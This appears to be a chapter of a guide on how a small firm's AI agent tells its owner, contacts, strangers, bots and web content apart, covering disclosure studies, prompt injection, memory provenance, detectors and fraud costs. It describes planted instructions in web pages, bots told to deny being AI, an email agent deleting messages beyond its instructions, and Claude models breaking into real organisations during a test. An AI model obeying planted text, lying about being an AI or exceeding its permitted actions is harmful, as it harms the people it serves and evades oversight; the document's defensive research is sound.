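*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The researchers put 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", to six systems in text and to two of those six in voice. They varied the operator's instructions, from a plain "You are a helpful assistant" to orders never to admit being an AI. Each system answered 7,000 times in text. GPT-4o sorted the answers, and people checked some of them. Only a clear admission counted as disclosure, so an evasion such as "that's kinda deep for me" counted as a failure.

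The table shows what the agent can learn when the other party doesn't clearly admit to being an AI. The last column is a likelihood ratio, calculated from the rates by assuming that people never claim to be AIs.

| The operator's instructions to the bot | How often it admitted being an AI, in text | How many times likelier a non-admission is from a person than from this bot |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Nearly always for most systems, much less often for Hume's EVI | Many times |
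| Play a named human character | Less than half the time for most systems | Less than 2 |
| Play the character and never break from it | Less often still | Closer to 1 |
| Play the character and never say you are an AI | Less than 1.5% of the time for every system | Less than 1.02 |

A "no" is therefore good evidence of a human only if a bot's operator wouldn't have wanted to hide that it was a bot, and the agent doesn't know who the operator is. The second row includes many operators who mean no harm. A company that names its customer-service bot Sarah and gives it an age and a hobby may unintentionally stop it from answering honestly. The fraudster behind the false bookings belongs in the last row, where "no, I'm human" is almost no evidence at all.

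If a counterparty says yes when asked whether it is a bot, that is strong evidence that it is one, whatever its instructions, because a person gains little by posing as software. The question takes one line, so the agent can ask it whenever the answer matters. The agent can believe a yes and leave its estimate nearly unchanged after a no.

Gausen and colleagues distinguish questions about identity from questions about role. A program can truthfully say that it is the hotel group's purchasing assistant, or even a maths tutor, because software can perform those roles, but it can't truthfully say that it is human. The agent should therefore ask "Am I speaking to a person or an AI?" rather than "Are you from the purchasing department?"

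Operators can't reliably make a system admit it is AI by adding an instruction. When Gausen and colleagues added "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the instructions of systems that were also told to hide it, the systems still admitted it less than 25% of the time. They want developers to train disclosure into the model itself, so that whoever deploys it can't switch it off. They advise against a standard phrase that would make any AI identify itself, because many people would never learn it and an attacker could train a model to ignore it. EU and Californian law already require some services to disclose that they are AI, but fraudsters are unlikely to comply.

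Each conversation in the experiment was a single question in English, and newer versions of several of the models have since appeared. The joinery agent would usually ask after several minutes of talk about staircases, when a bot might answer differently. Voice also affected the results inconsistently. GPT-4o admitted to being an AI more often when Gausen and colleagues spoke to it than when they typed, while Hume's system admitted it more often in speech or in text depending on its instructions. It is still worth asking politely at the start of a phone call, since the question takes only a few seconds.

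Suppose the visitor who wants a Tuesday appointment answers that she is an AI assistant booking for a Mr Okafor. That is no reason to refuse her, but the agent also needs to ask how to reach Mr Okafor. If she answers that she is human, the agent can book the appointment provisionally and ring the number she gave to confirm the address. Because a van will go to the address whoever typed it, that check works equally well for a person, an honest assistant and a program that lies.

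## Telling a message from anonymous content

The visitor in the chat window was talking to the agent, but nobody was when it looked up a hinge and opened the web page with the buried line about forwarding mail. The agent has no counterparty to identify in this case. It only has to notice that the line isn't a message from anyone it works for, and language models are unreliable at this.

A language model receives everything as one stream of text, including the firm's standing instructions, the owner's request, the web page and the model's own earlier replies. The runtime divides the stream with role labels, special markers that it places around each piece to show where the piece came from. Software inserts the markers, so the author of a web page can't normally add a real one. The hinge search might look like this, with the markers written out as words:

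| Role label | What the piece contains | Where the runtime got it |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Ask the owner before you write to a new address." | The firm's settings |
| User | "How wide is the brass hinge we use on fire doors?" | The owner's chat session |
| Tool | The hinge's dimensions and, further down, the line about forwarding mail | The web page |

Developers train many models to rank the labels, with system above user and user above tool. This ranking, usually called an *instruction hierarchy*, concerns which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict (*IH-Benchmark*, 2026). *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the tool label as marking outside content that the model should use but never obey.

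These labels are coarser than the agent needs. An agent usually reads its mail through a tool, so an email from the owner, the supplier's invoice and the hinge page can all arrive under the tool label. In a group chat, the runtime may put everyone's messages under the user label. The runtime therefore also has to name the sender in words, as in the tags that Li and Shi tested.

### Whether models go by the label

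Ye and colleagues studied four open models to find out what makes a model treat text as coming from the user. They wrapped the same passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage had. The words were identical under every label, so the probe could learn only the label's effect. They then put users' messages from 200 real conversations under the tool label. Depending on the model, the probe still rated those messages 76% to 88% likely to be the user's and at most 20% likely to be a tool's, because the models were responding to how the text sounded.

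This confusion predicted whether an agent would obey a planted instruction. In 1,000 trials, the agent had to summarise a web page to which the researchers had added an instruction to send out a private file. The instruction stayed the same, but the wording around it varied in 212 ways. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the probe rated the instruction least like a user's message, and 70% of the time when the probe rated it most like one. Text that simply attributed the instruction to the user had the strongest effect on the rating.

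In a separate test, agents obeyed more familiar planted instructions at most 2% of the time, except for one model that obeyed 26% of the time. When the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist by recognising known attacks and can't reliably tell who is speaking. If so, a model that ignores the hinge page's line may still obey an instruction that sounds more like the owner.

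Labels can also fail when nobody is attacking. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models tasks in which different sources asked for incompatible things, such as different styles for naming the fields in a file. When the user and a tool result disagreed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed the user in 69% of the replies that followed either. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, with reasoning turned off, did so in 53%. Some of the replies that followed the tool result may be reasonable, because it held a configuration setting that an owner might want the agent to respect. But at most 2.9% of replies flagged the disagreement or hedged, so an owner would seldom learn that the agent had dropped her instruction.

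A label in words also has some effect. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a statement that pointed to the wrong action and varied only whether a line above it marked the source as trusted or untrusted. Changing the label changed the model's action in 5.4% of cases. The statement lowered the model's score for supporting the correct action by 2.08 points when the source was marked trusted and by 1.10 when it was marked untrusted, so the untrusted label removed only about half of the statement's effect.

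A label only influences the model, so the runtime has to enforce it where the agent acts. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presented models with claims of approval backed by invalid proof. Two models requested the protected action in more than half of the trials, but a fixed check in front of the tool blocked every request. The joinery runtime could likewise refuse to send mail to an address that appears only on a web page.

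### Quotes, comments and attachments

Some inputs an agent receives are part message and part content. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between delivering a message, authorising an action and carrying it out, which are easy to confuse in these cases. For example, someone who passes on an approval may have no right to give it.

| What arrives | Who sends it | Who is only quoted |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's email, quoting the owner | The supplier | The owner |
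| A customer's complaint that the owner forwards | The owner | The customer |
| A comment in a shared document | The account that posted the comment | Anyone whose words the comment repeats |
| A contact's attachment | The contact | The attachment's author, if someone else wrote it |

Suppose the supplier's email quotes an earlier message in which the owner appears to agree to the new bank account. The email checks cover only the supplier's domain, so they don't show who wrote the quoted text, which anyone at the supplier could have typed. The runtime can look for the original in the owner's sent mail. If it finds the original, the quotation is good evidence of what she agreed to, but it isn't an order to the agent because she was writing to the supplier.

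When the owner forwards the complaint with the line "please answer this", she gives the agent a task, and the complaint is the material for it. If the customer wrote "refund my deposit today" in the complaint, that is still the customer's request, not the owner's.

The owner's line and the customer's complaint arrive together, under a label that names her. Laddha and colleagues found that when two conflicting instructions shared one message, models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. That favours the owner if she writes above the forwarded text and the customer if she writes below it. The runtime can separate the parts and label each with its author, treating any line it can't assign as quoted. But when the instructions came in separate messages, models followed the first one only 23% to 63% of the time, and most Qwen models tended to follow the later one. A runtime that splits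 forwarded mail should therefore test which order works with its own model, and may do better to put the owner's words last.

A comment in a shared document can be a real message. If the document service shows that the owner's account posted a comment mentioning the agent by name, the agent can treat it like a message from her in the team chat. A comment telling the apprentice to order screws may also come from the owner, but it isn't addressed to the agent. The body of the document is weaker evidence, because several people may have edited it and the text alone doesn't show who wrote which sentence.

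A contact who sends an attachment vouches for having sent it, but not necessarily for its contents. A price list on the supplier's own letterhead can count as the supplier's statement. If the supplier forwards a manufacturer's catalogue, the prices are the manufacturer's claims, and the supplier may not have read every page. An instruction to AI assistants inside that catalogue has no more standing than one on the hinge page.

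### How memory loses the source

An agent that correctly identifies who sent a message can lose that information when it summarises a long conversation or stores a short note to save space. Suppose the supplier, Oakyard, writes, "As agreed, you will pay into our new account from October." If the agent stores "The firm pays Oakyard into its new account from October", it has recorded the supplier's claim as a fact about the firm.

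Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often language models' memories give a statement more standing than its source allows. They wrote pairs of conversations in which the same statement came either from the user or from a source with no right to settle the matter, then had seven models write memories under seven sets of instructions. Some memories made this error in 48 of the 49 combinations. Overall, the systems left out 74.0% of the statements from sources without that right, kept 8.2% with their source intact and gave more standing to the other 17.8%, so about two thirds of the statements they kept had gained standing.

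Models that later received a memory without its source couldn't tell when to act on it. They took the action in 50.3% of the cases where they shouldn't have and in 49.4% of those where they should. Naming the source in the memory's text lowered the rate of wrongful actions only to 40.5%, while adding a separate label with the correct standing lowered it to 2.7%.

An agent's memory can go wrong without any outsider interfering. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an email agent deleted over two hundred messages that its owner had only asked it to review. The agent had lost her instruction to confirm before acting when its software condensed the conversation. In the paper's own tests, models kept records of changing permissions in made-up organisations, and they sometimes mistook a passing remark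 for a change in what someone may do. When the models wrote the record in one go from the full history, agents using it took 0.8% of the actions they should have refused. The figure was 27.7% when the models updated the record bit by bit, and 4.3% when they also rebuilt it from the full history after every third update.

In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) designed a memory that stores each statement with its source. They assume an attacker who controls the web pages, emails and documents that the agent reads. He can imitate the principal's style, claim her approval, and plant many copies of a text long before he needs them. He can't change her own messages, write directly to the memory, or forge the runtime's record of the channel each text came through. The protection depends on that record being correct.

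SAFE-Mem links each stored statement to the sentence it came from and adds three labels.

| Label | What it records | For the supplier's claim about the account |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | What the statement would do if the agent accepted it: describe, state a fact about someone, express a preference, set a rule or give permission | Permission |
| Authority | The strongest kind that the source may establish | Description, because it came by email from outside |
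| Scope | Whom that authority covers | The supplier |

A statement counts at the lower of two levels, its kind and its source's authority, so this one counts only as a description. The agent can use it to answer "What did Oakyard write about the account?" but not to decide where to send money. The same rule covers reported speech. If the owner says that the apprentice prefers early starts, her authority is high, but the statement only describes someone else, so the agent won't book early starts for her.

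The principal can give outside text more weight by asking the agent to keep it. If she says "keep the settings in this document", her request covers only those settings. A request inside the document to remember something carries no weight.

Li and colleagues tested this on 2,999 attacks, counting one as successful if the agent later relied on the planted memory. They also measured recall on 249 genuine requests to remember something, meaning the share the agent could later answer questions about. The table compares SAFE-Mem with having no defence and with a rival method that withholds everything derived from outside text.

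| Model | Successful attacks: no defence / SAFE-Mem / withhold all | Recall: no defence / SAFE-Mem / withhold all |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% / 2.6% / 2.7% | 75.9% / 86.3% / 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% / 6.2% / 2.4% | 79.5% / 85.9% / 9.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% / 1.5% / 0.5% | 71.5% / 84.3% / 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% / 1.9% / 1.4% | 78.3% / 83.1% / 2.0% |

Rewriting the attacks to exploit SAFE-Mem's design raised their success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points, which makes sense because the attacker's wording doesn't change the record of which channel the text came through. A language model judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 83.5% of a sample, so small differences in the table mean little. SAFE-Mem is weaker when outside text only suggests something about the user. Agents using it still stated this as fact in roughly half the cases. And if the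 user agrees when an assistant offers to remember a web page's advice, the advice gains her authority.

### Classifiers that look for hidden instructions

Many agents run a detector, a small classifier that reads each piece of outside text before the model does and blocks anything that looks like a planted instruction. Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. To get text that was certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks from two simulated settings, an office assistant and a customer-service desk, and saved the results. Liu then planted published attack texts in the same data. A third test set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

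The false alarms below are at each detector's normal setting. For the detection rates, Liu adjusted each detector to flag 1% of harmless texts.

| Detector | Harmless texts flagged: office / customer service | Planted instructions found: office / customer service / BIPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 0.7% | 82.2% / 100.0% / 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% / 0.0% | 73.8% / 90.8% / 3.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% / 0.0% | 69.4% / 57.9% / 10.4% |
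| PIGuard | 29.5% / 11.0% | 2.1% / 52.7% / 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% / 66.9% | 0.5% / 10.1% / 0.7% |

No detector did well on every test. PIGuard led on BIPIA because its training data included BIPIA material. It also gave the harmless confirmation "Password updated." the highest possible attack score. False-alarm rates were fairly consistent between the two simulated settings, so a firm can estimate its own by running a detector over a month of old mail. It can't predict the detection rate nearly as well, and an attacker who knows the detector would lower that rate further.

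False alarms also add up over a task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless texts in the office setting, but because each task needs several texts, it would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that reads ten texts per task would have about 9.6% of its tasks stopped (1 − 0.99¹⁰, if the errors are independent). Some honest senders will be flagged more often than others. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that harmless text containing security vocabulary was scored as a near-certain attack, so a bank's fraud warning might never reach the owner.

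A detector also checks only whether text resembles an attack, so a clean result doesn't show who wrote it. It may pass a false invoice, for example, because the invoice contains no instructions to an AI.

### Treating text as content unless a channel shows otherwise

The safest default is to treat all text as content, and to treat it as a message only when the runtime has a record of who sent it to the agent. The agent can still use content as information, so it can read the hinge's width from the page and ignore the line about mail. Text that imitates the owner has no authority, because her authority comes from her authenticated channel.

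Under this default, the agent will wrongly ignore some instructions from its owner. Suppose she leaves a list of Friday's jobs in a shared folder. The agent opens it with a tool, and nothing in the text shows that she wrote it. If she says in the team chat "do the jobs on Friday's list", the agent can treat the list as it stands then as her instructions. The runtime should save a copy at that point, so that the agent doesn't treat a line someone adds on Thursday night as approved by her.

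Following some instructions in content is part of doing the job properly. The supplier's invoice may include an instruction to quote reference 4471 with the payment. If the owner has told the agent to pay the invoice and it leaves out the reference because the invoice has no authority over it, the supplier may not be able to match the payment. The agent can follow this instruction because it only fills in a detail of something the owner requested. A new account number changes who gets the money, so it needs separate confirmation, even though it looks like a detail too.

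Sometimes a person uses a field meant for data to send the firm a message. Mrs Patel might type "please ring first, my husband is ill" into the notes box of the booking form. An agent that treats the box purely as data will send the van without calling. Attackers can use such fields too, and in Liu's customer-service test the instructions were planted in product names. The agent can treat the note as a request from whoever filled in the form. Ringing Mrs Patel first is harmless whoever wrote the note, but if it asked the agent to send her invoices to a different address, the agent should check with her before doing so.

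## What mistakes in each direction cost

The joinery agent can mistake each of the five kinds of counterparty for any of the other four, so it can make twenty different mistakes. The table gives a typical result of each. Here a bot is a program acting for someone the firm doesn't know, and a stranger is a person.

| True kind | Taken for the principal | Taken for a known contact | Taken for a stranger | Taken for a bot | Taken for anonymous content |
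|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Principal** | Correct | The agent answers the owner but won't follow her orders | She can't use her own agent | She gets a stock reply | The agent ignores her instruction |
| **Known contact** | The supplier can order payments from the firm | Correct | A genuine invoice goes unpaid | Mrs Patel can't change her delivery date | The supplier's warning of a late delivery gets no reply |
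| **Stranger** | The caller gets the payroll file | The firm pays a forged invoice | Correct | A new customer can't book a visit | An enquiry gets no answer |
| **Bot** | A program gives the agent orders | A program gets credit meant for a customer | The van goes to a house that doesn't exist | Correct | The hotel group's order gets no answer |
| **Anonymous content** | The agent obeys the line in the hinge page | An invented price counts as the supplier's | The agent writes a pointless reply | Little harm | Correct |

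The kinds run roughly from most to least trusted, so mistakes to the left of "Correct" are false acceptances and those to the right are false rejections. Mistakes in the first column are the most dangerous because the agent does what the counterparty asks. If the agent takes the timber supplier for the owner, the mistake can look harmless for years because an honest supplier won't exploit it, but a thief who gets into the supplier's mailbox will.

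### A stranger taken for a contact or the principal

In business email compromise, a criminal uses a hijacked or imitated email address to trick someone into sending money. The £4,800 invoice with the new bank account would be a typical case. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims, mostly in the US. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of this kind for 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, an average of about $123,000 each. They made up 2.5% of all complaints and 14.6% of all losses.

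Complaints rose 16% from 2024, while the average loss fell from about $129,000. Criminals may be turning to smaller targets, or smaller victims may now be more willing to report, but the totals don't show which.

The average is a poor guide for a six-person firm because a few huge thefts raise it. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudster's account, which adds as much to the total as a thousand thefts of $6,000. The figures also come from mistakes by people, so they indicate what it costs to pay the wrong party but not how often an agent would do so.

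Businesses lost more than $30 million to AI-related business email compromise in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). That is about 1% of all losses to business email compromise, but the true share may be much higher because victims can rarely tell whether a fraudster used AI to write an email.

Victims sometimes get the money back if they act quickly. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen funds before the thief moves them. In 2025 it handled 3,900 thefts and attempted thefts worth $1.16 billion, and banks froze 58% of the money. The average victim probably does worse, since the team took on a small fraction of the year's million complaints.

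The Oregon city recovered its money partly because of an earlier victim. In March 2025 an elderly buyer in Missouri, who was about to close on a property, received an email that seemed to come from the company handling the sale and sent $1.3 million to the account listed in it. The FBI team had the account frozen and learned that its owner was also a scam victim, whom the criminals had told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. When the city's money reached the same account a month later, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the city's bank was able to recall it.

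A disclosure can't be reversed the way a bank can sometimes reverse a payment. If the agent emails the payroll file to an impostor who calls and says he is standing in for the accountant, he has the employees' bank details for good, and the firm may never connect a later fraud with that call.

### The principal or a contact taken for a stranger

A false rejection usually causes a delay. If the owner loses her paired phone, she has to drive to the office to approve a new one, and whatever she wanted done waits until then. The harm depends mostly on what was delayed. A late reply about hinges does no harm, but a late timber order can leave two fitters idle for a day.

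Making recovery easier reduces this harm but also helps impostors, since anyone can claim to have lost a phone. In SIM swapping, for example, criminals persuade a phone company to move a victim's number to a SIM card they hold. The company accepts the impostor and cuts off its real customer, so it makes both mistakes at once. The FBI received 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025, with an average loss of about $17,900.

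False rejections are hard to count. For example, when a bank declines a suspicious card payment, it usually learns whether the payment was genuine only if the customer complains, and many customers just use another card.

Suppose a bank checks 100,000 payments of £50, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its check stops 80 of the fraudulent payments and wrongly declines 1% of the genuine ones.

| | Payments declined | Value |
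|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | £4,000 |
| Genuine | 999 | £49,950 |

The bank declines about 12 genuine payments for each fraud it stops. If one in ten of those customers gives up on the purchase, shops lose about £5,000 in sales. That is more than the fraud prevented, though the shops lose only the profit on those sales. A bank that counted every declined payment as prevented fraud would report £53,950, over 13 times the true figure. The numbers are invented, but the same problems arise whenever fraud is rare and the check makes even a few mistakes.

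The joinery agent's own records would have the same problem. A log of forty blocked emails looks like forty attacks averted, and the owner can find out how many came from genuine customers only by reading them. Most customers who received no answer have gone elsewhere without telling her.

Language models can make false rejections even when the runtime has identified everyone correctly, as GPT-5 did in Li and Shi's tests.

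### Confusing people and bots

If each of last month's eleven false bookings wasted £40 of time and fuel, mistaking bots for people cost the firm £440. Mistaking a customer for a bot can easily cost more. If the firm makes £900 on a staircase, turning away one genuine customer cancels out the savings from blocking two months of such bookings. As with CAPTCHAs, the owner sees the wasted visits but never hears from the customers who left.

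Mistaking a person for software can also break the law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, so a joinery firm that buys a ready-made agent would not normally be one. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, though authorities can consider a small firm's size.

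The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the EU AI Act, postponed only a different duty in Article 50, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. That duty is to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply.

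Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent is expected to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. One clear notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the agent must also answer truthfully if someone asks what it is. Calling itself an "assistant" isn't enough, and neither is a tone alone on a phone call. When the joinery agent rings Mrs Patel, it could say, "This is an AI calling for the joinery firm about Friday's fitting." The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

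An AI system doesn't have to disclose that it is an AI when this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Exchanges between programs are also exempt if no person will see the output. An agent should still disclose to every counterparty rather than try to work out which ones are human. Mistaking a person for a program would leave the person uninformed, whereas telling a program wastes one sentence. The European Commission similarly recommends that, when a provider can't predict whether its agent will meet people, the agent identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them.

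The exemption also limits what the joinery agent can learn when the other side doesn't identify itself. The hotel group's program doesn't have to announce itself when it calls the firm's endpoint, because it is talking to another program. But an honest assistant booking a visit through the chat window should identify itself if a person at the firm may be reading.

### A real party taken for part of a test

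An agent can also wrongly conclude that its counterparty isn't real. Suppose the owner tries out the agent with made-up invoices and tells it that this is only a test, but forgets to disconnect the agent's mailbox. The agent may then email a real person a demand for £9,000 that they don't owe.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a far more serious case. Anthropic tests its Claude models' security skills in exercises where they have to break into a fictional organisation's computers. It told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, the models did have access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. When a model reached real systems, Anthropic writes, "it treated them as part of the exercise."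 In the most serious incident, the model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Anthropic found these incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. It looked only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, and the two organisations it had reached by its 30 July announcement hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the search had missed, and reported that a much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. These counts come from the company whose models did the damage, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

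The models had a reason for their mistake, since the party that set the task had told them nobody real was there. They differed in how they responded when signs of the truth appeared:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing in the simulation.
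- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

Anthropic warns against reading much into three separate incidents. A fourth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that this model considered that it might have reached an unrelated organisation in only 1% of its reasoning passages. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it described the target as built for the exercise 79% of the time, and as a real machine that belonged to the exercise the other 21%. A model's later answers are weak evidence of what guided it at the time, but here they match its written reasoning during the run.

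The opposite mistake, taking a made-up customer for a real one, does little harm. The agent may refuse or ask for confirmation, and at worst it spoils the test. An agent should therefore assume that any party it can reach is real, even if its instructions call the exercise a test. The owner can protect Mrs Patel more reliably by disconnecting the mailbox before the trial.

### Why the two kinds of cost differ

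False acceptances tend to be rare and hard to undo, and they tend to be large because an impostor usually asks for the most valuable thing he thinks he can get. False rejections tend to be frequent, but each is usually small because the genuine requests an agent wrongly refuses are ordinary business, most of it worth little on any given day. They also tend to go unrecorded. The firm finds a stolen payment in its own accounts, but a rejected customer bears part of the loss and has no reason to report it.

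We can test the first half of this against the FBI's figures for 2025. Each row below is a kind of fraud in which someone posed as a party the victim trusted or took over that party's account or number.

| Type of fraud | Complaints | Average reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $123,000 |
| Account takeover | About 4,700 | $77,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $45,000 |
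| Impersonating a government | 32,424 | $25,000 |
| SIM swapping | 971 | $18,000 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $1,100 |

Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get money or login details, is the clear exception. It produced more complaints than any other crime, with an average loss of about $1,100. The actual harm is probably greater, because a stolen password can lead to a theft that the FBI lists under another heading. Still, an agent that reads a public mailbox should expect many small attempts and an occasional large one.

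False acceptances also go unrecorded more often than is usually assumed. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives a record $15.9 billion in reported scams and estimates of more than $500 billion a year. The two figures may not cover the same countries or types of fraud, so the ratio between them means little. One man in the report was too ashamed to tell most of his family that he had lost $800,000 of his retirement savings, which suggests why some victims stay silent. Payment of a forged invoice is more likely to be discovered than a leaked file, because the real supplier eventually asks for the money. A leak prompts no such request, and the organisations that Claude broke into learned of the break-ins from Anthropic.

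Wrongly rejecting one genuine message can cost as much as a theft. Suppose a firm has paid a forged invoice, and its agent's detector for planted instructions blocks the bank's warning. The FBI tells victims of fraudulent transfers to contact their bank at once, because thieves soon move the money. By the time the owner learns of the fraud, it may be too late for the bank to freeze the money.

The owner might also ring from a borrowed phone to stop a payment to the wrong account. If the agent refuses because it can't verify her, the firm could lose the full £4,800. If it holds the payment and the caller turns out to be an impostor, the supplier waits another hour for its money.

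## Combining the signals into a decision

The supplier's email about the new bank account passed the domain checks, so it is less likely to be a forgery, but it could still be one. Before the agent changes the account, it needs to know how likely a forgery is and how much harm would come from accepting a forged email or rejecting a genuine one. The runtime can calculate this with a few lines of arithmetic.

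### From signals to a probability

Suppose that 2% of the emails asking the firm to change a supplier's bank details are fake. Suppose also that 95% of the genuine ones pass the domain check, and that 20% of the fakes pass it too, mostly because they come from hijacked mailboxes. These figures are invented, and so are the costs used later. In 10,000 such emails, the agent would see:

| | Fake | Genuine |
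|---|---|---|
| Pass the domain check | 40 | 9,310 |
| Fail it | 160 | 490 |

Of the 9,350 emails that pass, 40 are fake, or 0.43%. Of the 650 that fail, 160 are fake, or about 25%.

The calculation is shorter with odds, which here means the number of fake emails for each genuine one. The odds before the agent looks at a signal are the prior odds, and the odds afterwards are the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio connects them:

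posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(fake | signal) / P(genuine | signal) = P(fake) / P(genuine) × P(signal | fake) / P(signal | genuine)

For an email that passes, this gives odds of 2/98 × 20/95 ≈ 0.0043, or about one fake for every 233 genuine emails. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*), which is again 0.43%.

The prior odds have to match the type of request. The 2% applies to emails that ask for a change of bank details. If the runtime started from the rate for all supplier mail, it would have to count the request itself as a signal, because fraudsters ask for new bank details far more often than real suppliers do.

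### How sure the agent has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the party is false, *L*ₐ the loss from a false acceptance and *L*ᵣ the loss from a false rejection. If the agent acts, it loses *p* × *L*ₐ on average. If it refuses, it loses (1 − *p*) × *L*ᵣ. Acting is the cheaper of the two only when

*p* < *L*ᵣ / (*L*ᵣ + *L*ₐ).

If the agent puts a thief's account on file, the thief will probably receive payment for this invoice and perhaps three more like it before the real supplier complains, so *L*ₐ is about £20,000. Refusing a genuine change means a late payment and an awkward phone call, say £20. The threshold is 20/20,020, or 0.1%. The 0.43% chance of fraud is more than four times that, so the email is too risky to act on even though it is almost certainly genuine.

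*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $5,000 payment if it is above about 2.3%.

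The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so the owner doesn't need exact figures. She only needs to judge that paying a thief would be about a thousand times as bad as annoying the supplier. But she has to measure both losses from the same starting point. Elkan shows that this wasn't done in published cost figures for a set of loan applications, which counted a missed profit as a cost in one place and left it out in another. The joinery firm would make a similar mistake if it counted a stopped theft as £20,000 gained and a successful one as £20,000 lost. Stopping the theft leaves the firm where it was, so this would count the money twice and halve the threshold.

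The runtime should determine *L*ₐ from the action the agent is about to take, such as changing a payee or sending a file, rather than from the message's description of it, because a fraudster may describe a change of payee as a formality.

### The option to check first

Besides acting or refusing, an agent can decline to decide. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out the best rule for a recognition system that has this option, and how its error rate falls as it declines more cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives a version of the rule that assigns a loss to declining, and the system declines whenever its expected loss from deciding is greater.

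For the joinery agent, declining means ringing the supplier on the number it already has. Suppose a call costs £3 of somebody's time and misses 5% of fakes, because a thief may have the supplier's phone or a clerk may confirm without checking. The agent acts if the supplier confirms and refuses otherwise. The table compares the average cost of each choice for two requests from the same address, one about the bank details and a harmless-looking one to move a delivery. A forged delivery change might waste a fitter's day, so its *L*ₐ is £200. The chance of forgery is 0.43% in both cases.

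| | Change the bank account | Move a delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | £86 | 86p |
| Refuse | £20 | £20 |
| Ring first | £7 | £3 |

The agent should ring about the bank account and move the delivery at once. Even if one genuine supplier in ten didn't answer the phone and the agent refused all of those, ringing would cost about £9, less than half the cost of refusing outright.

There is a range of probabilities in which a check is worth making. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds of this kind for doctors, who can withhold a treatment, test first or treat without testing. With the costs above, the agent's thresholds are:

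| Request | Act at once | Ring first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a delivery | *p* below 1.6% | 1.6% to 57% | above 57% |
| Change the bank account | *p* below 0.016% | 0.016% to 1.7% | above 1.7% |

An email that failed the domain check has a *p* of about 25%. If it asks to move a delivery, the agent should call the supplier. If it asks the agent to use new bank details, the agent should refuse even if it can call the supplier, because a confirming call would only lower *p* to about 1.6%, sixteen times the level at which the agent can safely pay. The agent would need a stronger check, such as the owner speaking to the director she has known for nine years.

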